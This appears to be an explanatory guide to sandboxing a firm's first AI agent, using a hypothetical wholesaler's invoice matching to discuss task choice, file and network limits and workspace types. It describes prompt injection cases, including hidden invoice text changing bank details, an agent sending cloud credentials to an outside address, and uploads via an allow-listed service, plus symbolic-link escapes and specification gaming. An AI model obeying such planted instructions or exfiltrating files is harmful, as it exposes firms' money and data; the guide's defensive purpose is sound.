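# Sandboxing the first deployment of an AI agent in an organisation: workspaces, data, permitted actions and staff learning

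## What AI agents do in an organisation and why first trials are limited

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text; on its own it can draft a letter but cannot send it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines an agent as one or more generative models plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and lets it act at its own discretion. In older automation, a programmer has written every branch in advance, whereas an agent chooses its next step as it works.

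Large firms have moved fastest to adopt agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. These figures come from 1,719 people who answered an online survey, and a representative sample of firms suggests lower adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. A smaller firm that adopts an agent now probably has little experience of its own to draw on.

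### One invoice through the loop

A hypothetical wholesaler with 200 staff receives 1,500 supplier invoices a month. Clerks match each invoice to its purchase order, check it against the record of what reached the warehouse, and prepare the payment. The firm wants to try an agent for this work.

An invoice for order number 4471 arrives, charging £814 for 44 cases of olive oil at £18.50 a case. The software around the model gives it the firm's standing instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. The model responds with a structured request that contains the name of a tool (say, "find purchase order") and the details to pass to it (4471). The software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input, which now shows that the firm ordered 40 cases. The quantities don't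 match, so the model requests the warehouse record, which shows that 40 cases arrived.

At this point the agent could draft a payment of £740, put the invoice on hold, or write to the supplier about the four missing cases. Each option is defensible, and the firm has no written rule for choosing among them. The agent keeps reading, choosing a tool, acting and reading the result until the model produces a final message instead of another tool call, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Yagubyan (2026) set that limit at ten in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*

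The model reaches the accounts only through the software around it, which presents a credential (a password, key or token) to prove who is calling and what the caller may do. If the wholesaler gives the agent the finance manager's login, the agent can use every function open to the finance manager, including those unrelated to invoices. This breaks the security rule of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task requires.

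The wholesaler's accounting system is a live system, meaning that the organisation's real work depends on it (engineers call it production). Software teams usually test changes before release in a staging environment, which is a copy of a live system. A staging environment can still be unsafe for an agent. If the copy holds a working credential for the company's mail server, any email the agent sends to a supplier from it will really be delivered. A sandbox is stricter because its technical limits keep the agent's actions from reaching anything outside it.

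### Three kinds of harm

An agent with access to the wholesaler's systems could disclose data, for example by attaching one supplier's price list to an email to another. It could make a wrong change, such as approving £814 for £740 worth of oil or overwriting a supplier's bank account number. It could also delete open orders, or repeat a query so often that the accounting system stops responding for everyone. Security specialists call these threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. NIST points out that such threats can come from a model that nobody has attacked, for instance through "specification gaming", where the system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose.

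The firm can undo some of these harms more fully than others. It can restore deleted orders from a backup, but this takes some hours and loses whatever staff entered since the last copy. A clerk can correct a bank account number in a minute, but the money may already be gone by the time somebody notices the error. The firm cannot take back a price list once a competitor has received it by email.

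*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which mistakes to expect. The researchers tested 15 models, partly on a simulated customer service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. There they looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who argued against the rules. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Still, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models, which is a concern for a firm whose agent handles money all day. A language model judged the violations, which the researchers list as a limitation.

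### Why ordinary software testing falls short

An AI agent can take different actions in response to the same request, so testers cannot expect a result to repeat as they usually can with conventional software.

Yagubyan measured how much an agent's actions vary when it repeats the same task. Six models each ran 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model. One score compares the order of tools in two runs. It is calculated by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tools into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from one. If one run reads the invoice, finds the order, checks the delivery and drafts the payment, while another skips the delivery check, the score is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. A second score compares the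 details the agent passed to each tool, dividing the number common to both runs by the number of distinct details across the two. Two draft payments with the same order and supplier but different amounts share two of four distinct details, so they score 0.5. The average scores were 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the details. The details score averaged 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for well-specified ones.

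Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in the details and failure at the task, and considers the variation benign. That is plausible for search terms, date formats or the wording of a message. The conclusion applies less well to payments, where the varying detail may be an amount or an account number. The study also has a single author and tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

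Newer models still have this problem. Rabanser and colleagues included releases up to mid-2026 and ran every task five times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero wherever the provider allowed it. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over the tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, while four successes out of five score 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. Many also gave different results when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models. On identical inputs, the most consistent model produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, and the least consistent produced 4.2.

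Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles a certain kind of invoice correctly nine times in ten, and each run is independent. It then has a 90 per cent chance of passing one test and a 59 per cent chance of passing five in a row, so five passes are weak evidence that it is reliable. If all 1,500 invoices in a month were of this kind, the agent would get about 150 wrong.

The other difficulty is prompt injection, where someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The Record, a cyber security news site, gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling a recruitment system to approve the candidate. An invoice could similarly contain a line of white type stating that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the record needs updating before payment. A clerk would not see the line, but the model would receive it in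 the same stream of text as the firm's own instructions.

SQL injection is an older attack of this sort, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers dealt with it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Filters and special training add the distinction on top of the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes a passage in which the centre accepts that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated".

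*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply, so a clerk who read only that reply would miss the attack. In one scenario, a fake marketing email led an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

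The researchers treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-exchange attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks occur. Participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages a dishonest supplier would not normally have. The organisers have repeated the competition with later models, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the harms participants try to cause include unintended financial transactions. Even a rate of 0.5 per cent means that one attempt in 200 succeeds, and an attacker can send more invoices at almost no cost.

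Tests are still worth running because they find common faults with little effort. But no practical number of passed tests can rule out a bad run, so a firm also needs limits that work even when the agent does the wrong thing.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six cyber security agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership take the same position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate produced it jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

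The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Deployment should proceed in phases, with access and autonomy growing as operators learn the system's limits. Meanwhile, sandboxing or restricted interfaces, which expose only a few of an application's functions, can limit what the agent can do. Until security practices and evaluation methods mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency gains. The agencies also note that dropping or simplifying a low-value process may carry less risk than using an agent for it. In a companion blog reprinted by New Business, the British centre says that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

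One invented scenario in the guidance resembles the wholesaler's case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted identity. If the organisation had applied least privilege, the attacker could have done far less.

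The wholesaler's plan is too ambitious by the agencies' standard. Preparing payments involves bank details and money, so it is hard to call the task low-risk or non-sensitive. A reduced version, in which the agent reads copies of invoices and proposes matches for a clerk to check, fits the advice much better.

The guidance is not binding, and its disclaimer describes the material as general in nature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report no trial of their recommendations, so they give no figure for how much harm phased deployment prevents. They write for government and critical infrastructure as well as industry, and a wholesaler could fairly reply that its failures would do less harm than a power company's. Yet the agencies concede that current evaluations only partly capture the conditions of real use, so a firm has weak grounds for believing that its own agent is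 the exception. The measurements of inconsistency and prompt injection also give it reason to doubt this.

A first deployment involves four main choices, about the workspace, the data, the permitted actions and the people who supervise the agent. The workspace is the set of files, accounts, applications and network connections that the agent can reach. The data in it may be real, redacted or invented, and this determines what a leak would expose. The permitted actions determine what the agent can alter, delete or send. The people who watch the agent work can limit the harm from its mistakes. A wrong match, for example, does little damage if a clerk who knows the suppliers catches it before anyone pays. For the wholesaler, a cautious setup would be a separate folder holding a copy of the order records, and invoices with the bank details masked. The agent would have no means of paying or emailing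 anyone, and accounts staff would check every match it proposed.

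## Choosing the first task

Before it builds a workspace, the wholesaler has to decide what the agent will do and whether the job needs one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise first considering whether the process can be dropped or simplified. If ten suppliers send half of the 1,500 monthly invoices, the firm could ask each of them for one consolidated invoice a month. This would eliminate about 740 invoices without new software, although the ten consolidated invoices would be longer.

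### Whether the task needs an agent

The next alternative is ordinary automation, such as robotic process automation (RPA), which is software that repeats fixed steps, often through the same screens a clerk would use. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), a comparison of RPA and agents in healthcare, summarises earlier research on the trade-off. RPA lowers the error rate on routine work, but somebody has to reconfigure it when a web page's layout changes. Agents adapt better to such changes but may cost more to run at scale.

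Most office jobs contain some steps that suit fixed rules and others that don't, so a firm does better to decide step by step. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) proposes such a method for IT operations in financial services, labelling each task deterministic, probabilistic or heuristic. For the wholesaler, comparing 44 cases on an invoice with 40 on an order is deterministic, because the same numbers always give the same answer. Reading a badly scanned invoice is probabilistic. Deciding what to do about the four missing cases is heuristic, because it takes judgement.

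Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, argue that in structured work a language model should only extract information, and that databases and fixed procedures should do the rest. Part of their argument is a short proof. Call the invoice X and the firm's records K. A small model extracts the order number, quantities and prices from X, and a fixed procedure compares them with K. If the procedure is correct and the records are complete, a wrong answer can arise only from a failed extraction, so

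Pr(wrong answer) ≤ Pr(extraction fails).

A model that misread one invoice in 100 would then cause, on average, no more than 15 wrong matches a month.

The proof is only a weak argument against using an agent. Singh and colleagues compare their design with a small model that has no access to the records, whereas the wholesaler's agent can query them. The bound also assumes a correct rule for every case, and the firm has no rule for the missing olive oil. The firm could sensibly use a rule for exact matches and the agent for the rest. During a trial, though, giving the agent both kinds of case is worthwhile, because the firm can check the agent's answers on exact matches against the rule's.

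### Six criteria and their conflicts

If the job does call for an agent, the firm should judge the harm an error could do by the worst plausible mistake, not the typical one. Most wrong matches would take up a few minutes of a clerk's time, while a payment to a fraudster could cost thousands of pounds. The harm also grows with the number of other processes that rely on the output.

Reversibility needs its own rating because the size of an error does not determine whether it can be undone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Actions that create obligations, such as making a sale, are also hard to reverse.

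Sensitive data carries more risk if the agent keeps a memory between sessions, because details from one supplier's file could turn up in work on another's. A firm can reduce this risk by masking or replacing the data, so a poor rating for data sensitivity does not have to rule out a task.

Text from outsiders exposes an agent to prompt injection. The risk is higher with a customer service inbox, which anybody can write to, than with an internal price list, which only staff can edit. Invoices fall in between, because the wholesaler knows its suppliers but a criminal can forge an invoice in a supplier's name.

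A task is easy to check if a person can recognise a wrong answer without redoing the work. A clerk can confirm that an invoice matches the order and the delivery record by looking at all three, but somebody has to read the contract to find out whether a summary of it has left out a clause. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, cites research on firms that built advanced experimental agents but failed to put them into use because they had no way to verify the output.

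The last criterion is repetition. If an agent makes errors in a share p of cases, independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least one error in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 per cent, that chance is 23 per cent for a month's five contracts and 99 per cent for a hundred invoices.

These criteria often conflict. Writing the agenda for a weekly staff meeting carries very little risk, but it comes up only four times a month and requires no search through records. Even a faultless trial would teach the firm little about how the agent handles orders. Frequent tasks tend to be frequent because outsiders keep sending material, so they usually expose the agent to untrusted text.

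Some tasks that are easy to check may not need an agent, because if a fixed rule can check an answer, a fixed rule can often produce it. The best first tasks are laborious to do but quick to check. For example, when a supplier leaves the order number off an invoice, a clerk might take ten minutes to find the right order but only seconds to confirm that the agent has found it.

### Singapore's framework

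Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced the framework on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it on 5 June.

The framework has four dimensions: organisations should assess and bound the risks at the outset, make people meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls and processes, and enable users to act responsibly. Choosing the task is part of assessing and bounding the risks.

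IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, which sensitive data and external systems the agent can reach, whether it can change data as well as read it, and how easily people can reverse its changes. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, and exposure to untrusted material. It also rises when an outside company supplies or runs the agent, because the organisation can then see and control less of what the agent does. This will apply to most firms of the wholesaler's size, which are more likely to buy an agent than to build one. IMDA's list, which it says is not exhaustive, leaves out repetition and ease of checking, so a firm that relied on it alone could pick a very safe task and learn almost nothing.

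After choosing a use, an organisation can limit the agent's action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. That involvement can range from reviewing and approving every action to only observing and perhaps auditing the results later. The two limits are independent, so an agent might search every file in a firm while following a fixed procedure, or decide for itself how to work within a single folder.

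IMDA recommends that agents have least privilege and follow a standard operating procedure where the work has one. For the wholesaler, this could mean read-only access to orders and deliveries, and a fixed sequence of steps: read the invoice, find the order, check the delivery, propose a match. If the surrounding software enforces the sequence, the agent cannot skip the delivery check. IMDA prefers such built-in limits to written instructions, which a model may not follow. It also advises organisations to prepare a way to take the agent offline and to decide whether they can accept the remaining risk.

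Dayos, an automation company, contributed a case study on handing its internal IT requests to an agent. It first rated each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent now handles about 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection afterwards. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval before acting. The agent has no role in the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

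Dayos reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rate for any group, so the case illustrates the method without showing how well it works. The ratings are also open to dispute. Dayos rates a password reset as low in severity and fully reversible, but a reset for the wrong person could give an intruder access to an account, and nobody can undo what the intruder reads there.

Singapore is still developing its advice. On 7 October 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its existing frameworks for agents, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that a week later IMDA announced a starter kit for testing the steps an agent takes as well as its result.

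### Assist, pilot, automate or avoid

Koch and Wellbrock offer a quicker way to sort candidates, in which every proposed use ends in one of four decisions.

| Decision | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Systems are poorly integrated, the data is uncertain, or the work needs human judgement | Summaries, drafts, research briefs |
| Pilot | The work is frequent, troublesome and measurable, involves several systems, and allows for approval | Sorting service requests, preparing offers, reporting invoice exceptions |
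| Automate | Standard cases are stable, the data is digital, the risk is limited, and auditing and escalation are in place | Routing tickets, classifying documents, simple validation |
| Avoid | The legal, financial, safety, employment or surveillance risk is high | Dismissals, autonomous payments, safety control, monitoring employees |

Koch and Wellbrock describe the paper that proposes this matrix as conceptual and report no field study. They say that case studies and expert interviews should still test whether their methods lead to better choices. The matrix is a reasonable checklist, but it provides no evidence that tasks in the "pilot" row turn out well. The rows also overlap, since invoice matching includes both simple validation, which belongs under "automate", and exception reports, which belong under "pilot". This resembles the earlier split, which gave exact matches to a rule and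 the remainder to an agent.

### Four tasks at the wholesaler

Suppose staff at the wholesaler have suggested four tasks. The agent could summarise supplier contracts for the buyers, propose matches between invoices and orders, answer customer emails, or pay suppliers from the list of approved invoices. The illustrative ratings in the table run from 1 to 5, where 5 is best for a first trial.

| Criterion | Summarising contracts | Matching invoices | Answering emails | Paying suppliers |
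|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | 3 (missed notice period) | 4 (clerk's time) | 3 (wrong promise to a customer) | 1 (lost money) |
| Reversibility | 5 (rewrite the summary) | 5 (reject the proposal) | 1 (no recall once sent) | 1 (money may be gone) |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 (negotiated prices) | 3 (bank details, easy to mask) | 2 (customers' details) | 1 (live bank details) |
| Text from outsiders | 3 (few, known authors) | 2 (invoices, some possibly forged) | 1 (anyone can write) | 4 (approved list only) |
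| Ease of checking | 2 (read the whole contract) | 5 (compare three records) | 3 (check facts and tone) | 5 (compare with the list) |
| Repetitions a month | 1 (about 5) | 5 (1,500) | 5 (about 2,000) | 5 (up to 1,500) |
| Sum | 16 | 24 | 15 | 17 |

Matching invoices is the clear winner, but adding up the scores puts paying suppliers second, ahead of summarising contracts, which is harmless. Payments get 14 of their 17 points for being frequent, easy to check and fairly free of outside text, none of which brings back money sent to the wrong account. The total also counts frequency as an advantage whether or not the firm can afford the errors, even though more payments mean more errors. An agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong would make one or two bad payments in a typical month.

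Koch and Wellbrock's own scoring formula has this weakness. They rate a process from 1 to 5 on frequency (F), manual time (T), standardisability (St), data availability (D), system access (A), verifiability (V), risk (R), employee acceptance (E) and business value (B), and then calculate

S = F + T + St + D + A + V + (6 − R) + E + B.

A score of 38 or more marks a strong candidate for a pilot. A process with the worst possible risk rating gets one point for risk, but would still score 41 with full marks on the other eight items. If risk counted double, it would score 42 out of 50. However, Koch and Wellbrock intend the score to start a discussion. Their 90-day plan has the firm set its "no-go rules" before it draws up a shortlist, so the formula is misleading only if the firm skips that step.

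The wholesaler should therefore rule out any task that rates 1 for the cost of an error or for reversibility before it adds up the ratings. A low rating for repetition should not rule a task out, since a rare task makes the trial uninformative but not dangerous. This rule removes payments and emails, and the wholesaler can then rank contracts and invoices by their totals.

A veto applies only to one version of a task. If the agent drafted replies and a member of staff sent them, the reversibility score would rise from 1 to 5 and the emails could go back on the list. Koch and Wellbrock design their customer service agent this way for its first stage of live use. Emails would still be a worse first choice than invoices, because any stranger can write to the agent and a good reply has no single correct form.

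Payments are harder to make safe. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, told IMDA that it uses an agent for its monthly payroll. The agent never receives salaries or account numbers, and secure hardware blocks any action outside limits the human resources director has set in advance, including a ceiling on the total transfer. Few wholesalers could build that for a first trial. In Koch and Wellbrock's looser design for an invoice agent, the agent is not allowed to release payments above a threshold but could presumably release smaller ones. In a first trial the threshold should be zero, because a £500 limit would not stop a series of wrong payments of £499.

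The wholesaler chooses invoice matching and allows the agent only to propose matches. The main weakness of this choice is that invoices contain text from outsiders, which could include hidden instructions. The agent cannot pay anyone or edit a supplier's record, which limits the harm such instructions could do, but they could still produce a false match. Clerks should therefore check each proposal against the original records, not the agent's explanation.

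### The owner and the first team

The finance manager should own the trial, because the result affects the accounts. Koch and Wellbrock make the business owner accountable for selecting the use and monitoring quality, IT for connecting the systems, and security for permissions. They have management decide whether to expand the trial, which is useful because a manager who has championed a trial may be slow to end it. A case study in IMDA's framework describes a similar division at PwC Singapore for an agent that drafts internal reports. The "use case owner" is responsible for human oversight and for whether the use is appropriate, while other teams advise on risk, maintain the software and review the drafts. At a firm of 200 people, one IT manager may have to handle both systems and permissions, while the managing director decides whether to expand the trial.

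The clerks who already match invoices should be the first to use the agent because they know, for example, that a certain supplier always bills for part-cases. An IT team might be keener and would spot technical faults sooner, but it would lack this knowledge. IMDA makes a similar point about employees who generate code with an agent but lack the engineering skill to review it. Koch and Wellbrock also want employees to help select the task, partly because people who fear replacement may withhold what they know about the process. They offer no measurements for this, but it seems plausible, especially for clerks who have been told nothing about the future of their jobs.

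Reviewers also need time, clear criteria, access to the evidence and the authority to reject a proposal. Koch and Wellbrock point out that without these, reviewers are formally responsible but have no practical power. Checking 1,500 invoices a month at two minutes each would take 50 hours. The wholesaler could start with two clerks and 300 invoices. Checking these would take ten hours and still give a 95 per cent chance of exposing a fault that affects one invoice in 100.

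## Separating files and network access

In the trial, the agent needs to read copies of 300 invoices with their orders and delivery records, and to write a list of proposed matches. It does not need the payroll folder, the clerks' saved passwords or the web. A good workspace blocks access to all three, so the agent cannot reach them even if an instruction hidden in an invoice tells it to.

*How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post by Anthropic, describes an internal exercise without such limits. In February, a researcher used an email to trick a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt. Defences against prompt injection were little help because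 the instruction came from the agent's own user. Anthropic concludes that only the agent's environment could have stopped it, by keeping the file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a workspace needs both limits. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any sensitive file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can break out of the sandbox and regain network access. At the wholesaler, an agent with no network access could still overwrite the delivery records, while one that could see only the invoices could still send their prices to a competitor if it had network access. Firm boundaries also save staff time by reducing requests for approval, which the sandbox cut by 84 per cent in Anthropic's own use.

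### File limits

The wholesaler could give its agent three folders. The agent could read but not change the first two, which would hold copies of the invoices and of the order and delivery records. It could write only to the third, where it would save its proposed matches. If the invoice folder were writable too, the agent might change 44 cases to 40 by mistake, and a clerk checking the altered copy would see a match.

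Products divide these rights in different ways. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, offers read-only access, read-write access, and read-write access without deletion. The no-delete setting offers limited protection, because an agent that can write to a file can usually replace everything in it. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write only inside its working folder but read more widely. This default protects a programmer's system files from damage, but it would suit the wholesaler less well, because harm can occur as soon as the wrong person reads a payroll file.

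*Local sandboxing in the GitHub Copilot app* (GitHub, 2026) describes lists of writable, read-only and denied folders for the Copilot agent. According to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*, a denied folder stays blocked even if the agent has access to the folder that contains it. A firm could therefore open its accounts folder to the agent and deny the payroll folder inside it. Listing only the permitted folders is safer, because a list of denied folders won't cover payroll files that somebody later saves elsewhere.

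Links between folders can defeat all of these settings. A symbolic link is an entry in one folder that leads to a file stored in another. If the software checks where the link is but not where it leads, the agent can use a link inside a permitted folder to open a file outside it. Anthropic advises developers to follow the link first and then check the location it leads to. The wholesaler can avoid the problem by putting copies of the files in the folders instead of links.

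The firm also needs a way to undo changes inside the workspace. A snapshot is a saved state of a folder or a whole disk that the firm can restore after a bad run. At 300 invoices a month, the agent handles about 15 each working day, so with a snapshot every evening the firm would lose at most a day's proposals, which take a clerk half an hour to check. The agent must not be able to write to the snapshots. Its folders should not synchronise with the shared drive either, because the software would copy the agent's deletions to everyone else's computer.

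### Network limits

The strictest network limit is no connection at all. For most firms this can apply only to the agent's tools, because the agent has to send the text of every invoice to a model on the vendor's servers. *Local sandboxing for GitHub Copilot now generally available*, a notice of 7 October (GitHub, 2026), describes a sandbox that restricts the tools and commands Copilot starts, and treats the running of the model as a separate concern. A firm that wants to keep all invoice text on its premises has to run a model on its own hardware. Otherwise it depends on its contract with the vendor.

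Matching invoices requires no websites, so the wholesaler's tools don't need a network connection. An agent that tracked deliveries might need the carrier's site, in which case a firm can use an allow list, which names the permitted addresses and blocks all others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list may give an agent access beyond its intended privileges, so the firm should review the list whenever the task changes.

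A proxy can enforce the list. All the workspace's traffic has to pass through this program, which can refuse a request and record it. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox and asks the user about any address that is not on the list. During a trial, the IT manager should make that decision rather than a clerk who is busy processing an invoice.

The proxy's record is useful because an agent's final reply may leave out what it did. But most web traffic is encrypted, so unless the proxy decrypts it, the record shows the site's name and the amount of data but not the contents. An upload of the text of 300 invoices would be easy to miss because it is smaller than a typical phone photograph.

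Data can also leave through an address on the allow list, because every request carries some information out and many online services accept uploads from any customer. Anthropic learned of such a case in Cowork from an outside report. Cowork's allow list had to include the address of Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the uploads through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

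Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to this address only if they carry the session's own token. It now treats each entry on an allow list as permission to use every function at that address. The wholesaler would face the same risk if it allowed a cloud storage service so that the agent could fetch order files, because an attacker may have an account with the same service. The IT manager should therefore check whether a stranger could receive files at each address. Anthropic also found that the established isolation software in its products was dependable but a proxy it had written itself failed, and a small firm has even less reason to write its own.

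A computer whose internet access is blocked can often still reach the office network, including the accounting server. GitHub has separate settings for internet and local network access, but ilsoftware.it reported in September that on Linux the sandbox could not separately control local network access for commands the agent started.

Some tools bypass the network limits. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that in Cowork these include web search, the tool that fetches web pages, and connectors (add-ons that link the agent to other services). An agent could therefore still read the web even if the firm blocked every address. Owners of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn off web search, which makes sense for a task that never needs it.

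### Four forms of workspace

A dedicated folder on a clerk's computer takes minutes to set up and costs nothing. The agent can read and write whatever is in the folder. The operating system can block its access to the rest of the computer, but if the folder is only where the agent starts work, the agent has all the clerk's permissions, including access to files outside the folder.

Anthropic advises Cowork users to create a folder of this kind, back up important files, and avoid granting access to sensitive material such as financial documents. Invoices are financial documents, so the wholesaler would go against this advice by connecting a folder of real ones. Dartmouth College's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* also advises keeping financial records and passwords out of connected folders.

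Such advice depends on people choosing the right folder. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warns that somebody could accidentally connect a folder of student records, and that the university would have no audit trail of what the agent did with them. The warning describes an earlier version that kept session data on the user's laptop. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can now send records of Cowork's activity to their own monitoring tools, but these records only help a firm discover the mistake afterwards.

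The folder gives no protection if the agent can click and type on the screen as a person would. Anthropic states that this feature, called computer use, has no sandbox. Claude can use the applications a user approves to open, change or delete files outside the connected folders. Cowork normally asks before permanently deleting a file, but that safeguard does not cover computer use. The wholesaler should leave the feature off.

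A container separates the agent more fully. It packages a program with its own files and runs it apart from the other programs on the machine. The agent can read and change only what is in the container and in any folders the firm attaches to it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation. Containers start in seconds and the software is often free, but the firm needs somebody who can configure it. Apart from the attached folders, the main risk is that all containers on a machine share the same kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let the agent out of its container.

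Code that Claude writes and runs in Anthropic's chat service runs in a container on the company's servers. Anthropic adds gVisor, a protective layer between the program and the kernel, and keeps the container's files only during the session. An agent confined like this can do very little damage. But it has no access to the user's files and no lasting workspace, so it would be poorly suited to processing a month of invoices unless staff loaded the records each session.

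A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system and disk. The agent can read and write that disk and any folders the firm shares with it. A program called a hypervisor enforces the boundary from outside, so the agent could take full control of the imitation computer and still not reach the real one. Anthropic built the first version of Cowork this way because it did not expect office workers to judge technical commands. A virtual machine takes longer to set up than a container, uses more memory and needs its own security updates. It can also be less reliable. When Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product became unusable, so Anthropic moved the software that directs the agent outside it and left only code execution inside.

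Isolation can also hide an agent from the firm's own security software. Anthropic's business customers asked why their monitoring tools could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve activity logs, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. A firm that builds its own virtual machine can install monitoring software inside it, but has to remember to do so.

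The strongest separation comes from a separate cloud account or a hosted desktop, which is a computer in a provider's data centre that clerks use over a remote connection. The agent can read and write only what the firm uploads. The provider's isolation software and the account's permissions enforce this limit, and the agent cannot reach the office network unless somebody connects the two. The firm must pay a monthly charge, copy files in and out, and trust the provider with their contents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that poor segmentation between agents' environments lets an attacker who breaks into one move into others. A shared administrator login, for example, could undo the separation.

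Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks started on a desktop computer have run on Anthropic's servers for users on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Each session gets a temporary environment that cannot reach the company network, and Anthropic removes it when the session ends. The agent can still open connected folders through an application on the user's computer and read email through connectors. Anthropic points out that isolation limits where the code runs, not what Claude reads or does. A cloud session with access to the firm's email and shared drive could easily do more harm than a local container with no connections.

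For the wholesaler, a hosted desktop in its own account is probably the best choice. The IT manager can delete it after the trial, and the agent cannot reach the clerks' own computers. The desktop would hold the three folders, with a snapshot each evening, and its only outside connections would be to the model's vendor and to the clerks who collect the proposals. If the firm cannot manage this, a folder on a spare computer is a reasonable substitute, as long as the operating system enforces the limits and the folder contains no real bank details.

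### Testing the limits

Specialists also get these boundaries wrong. In 2026, AI laboratories' agents reached real organisations during tests, some of which were misconfigured, according to reports from Anadolu Agency in July and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in August.

A settings file can fail without any warning. On 25 September 2026 GitHub released a tool that checks the files companies use to control Copilot, because formatting errors and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by the software consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's notice and recommends starting a fresh session to see which rules the agent has loaded.

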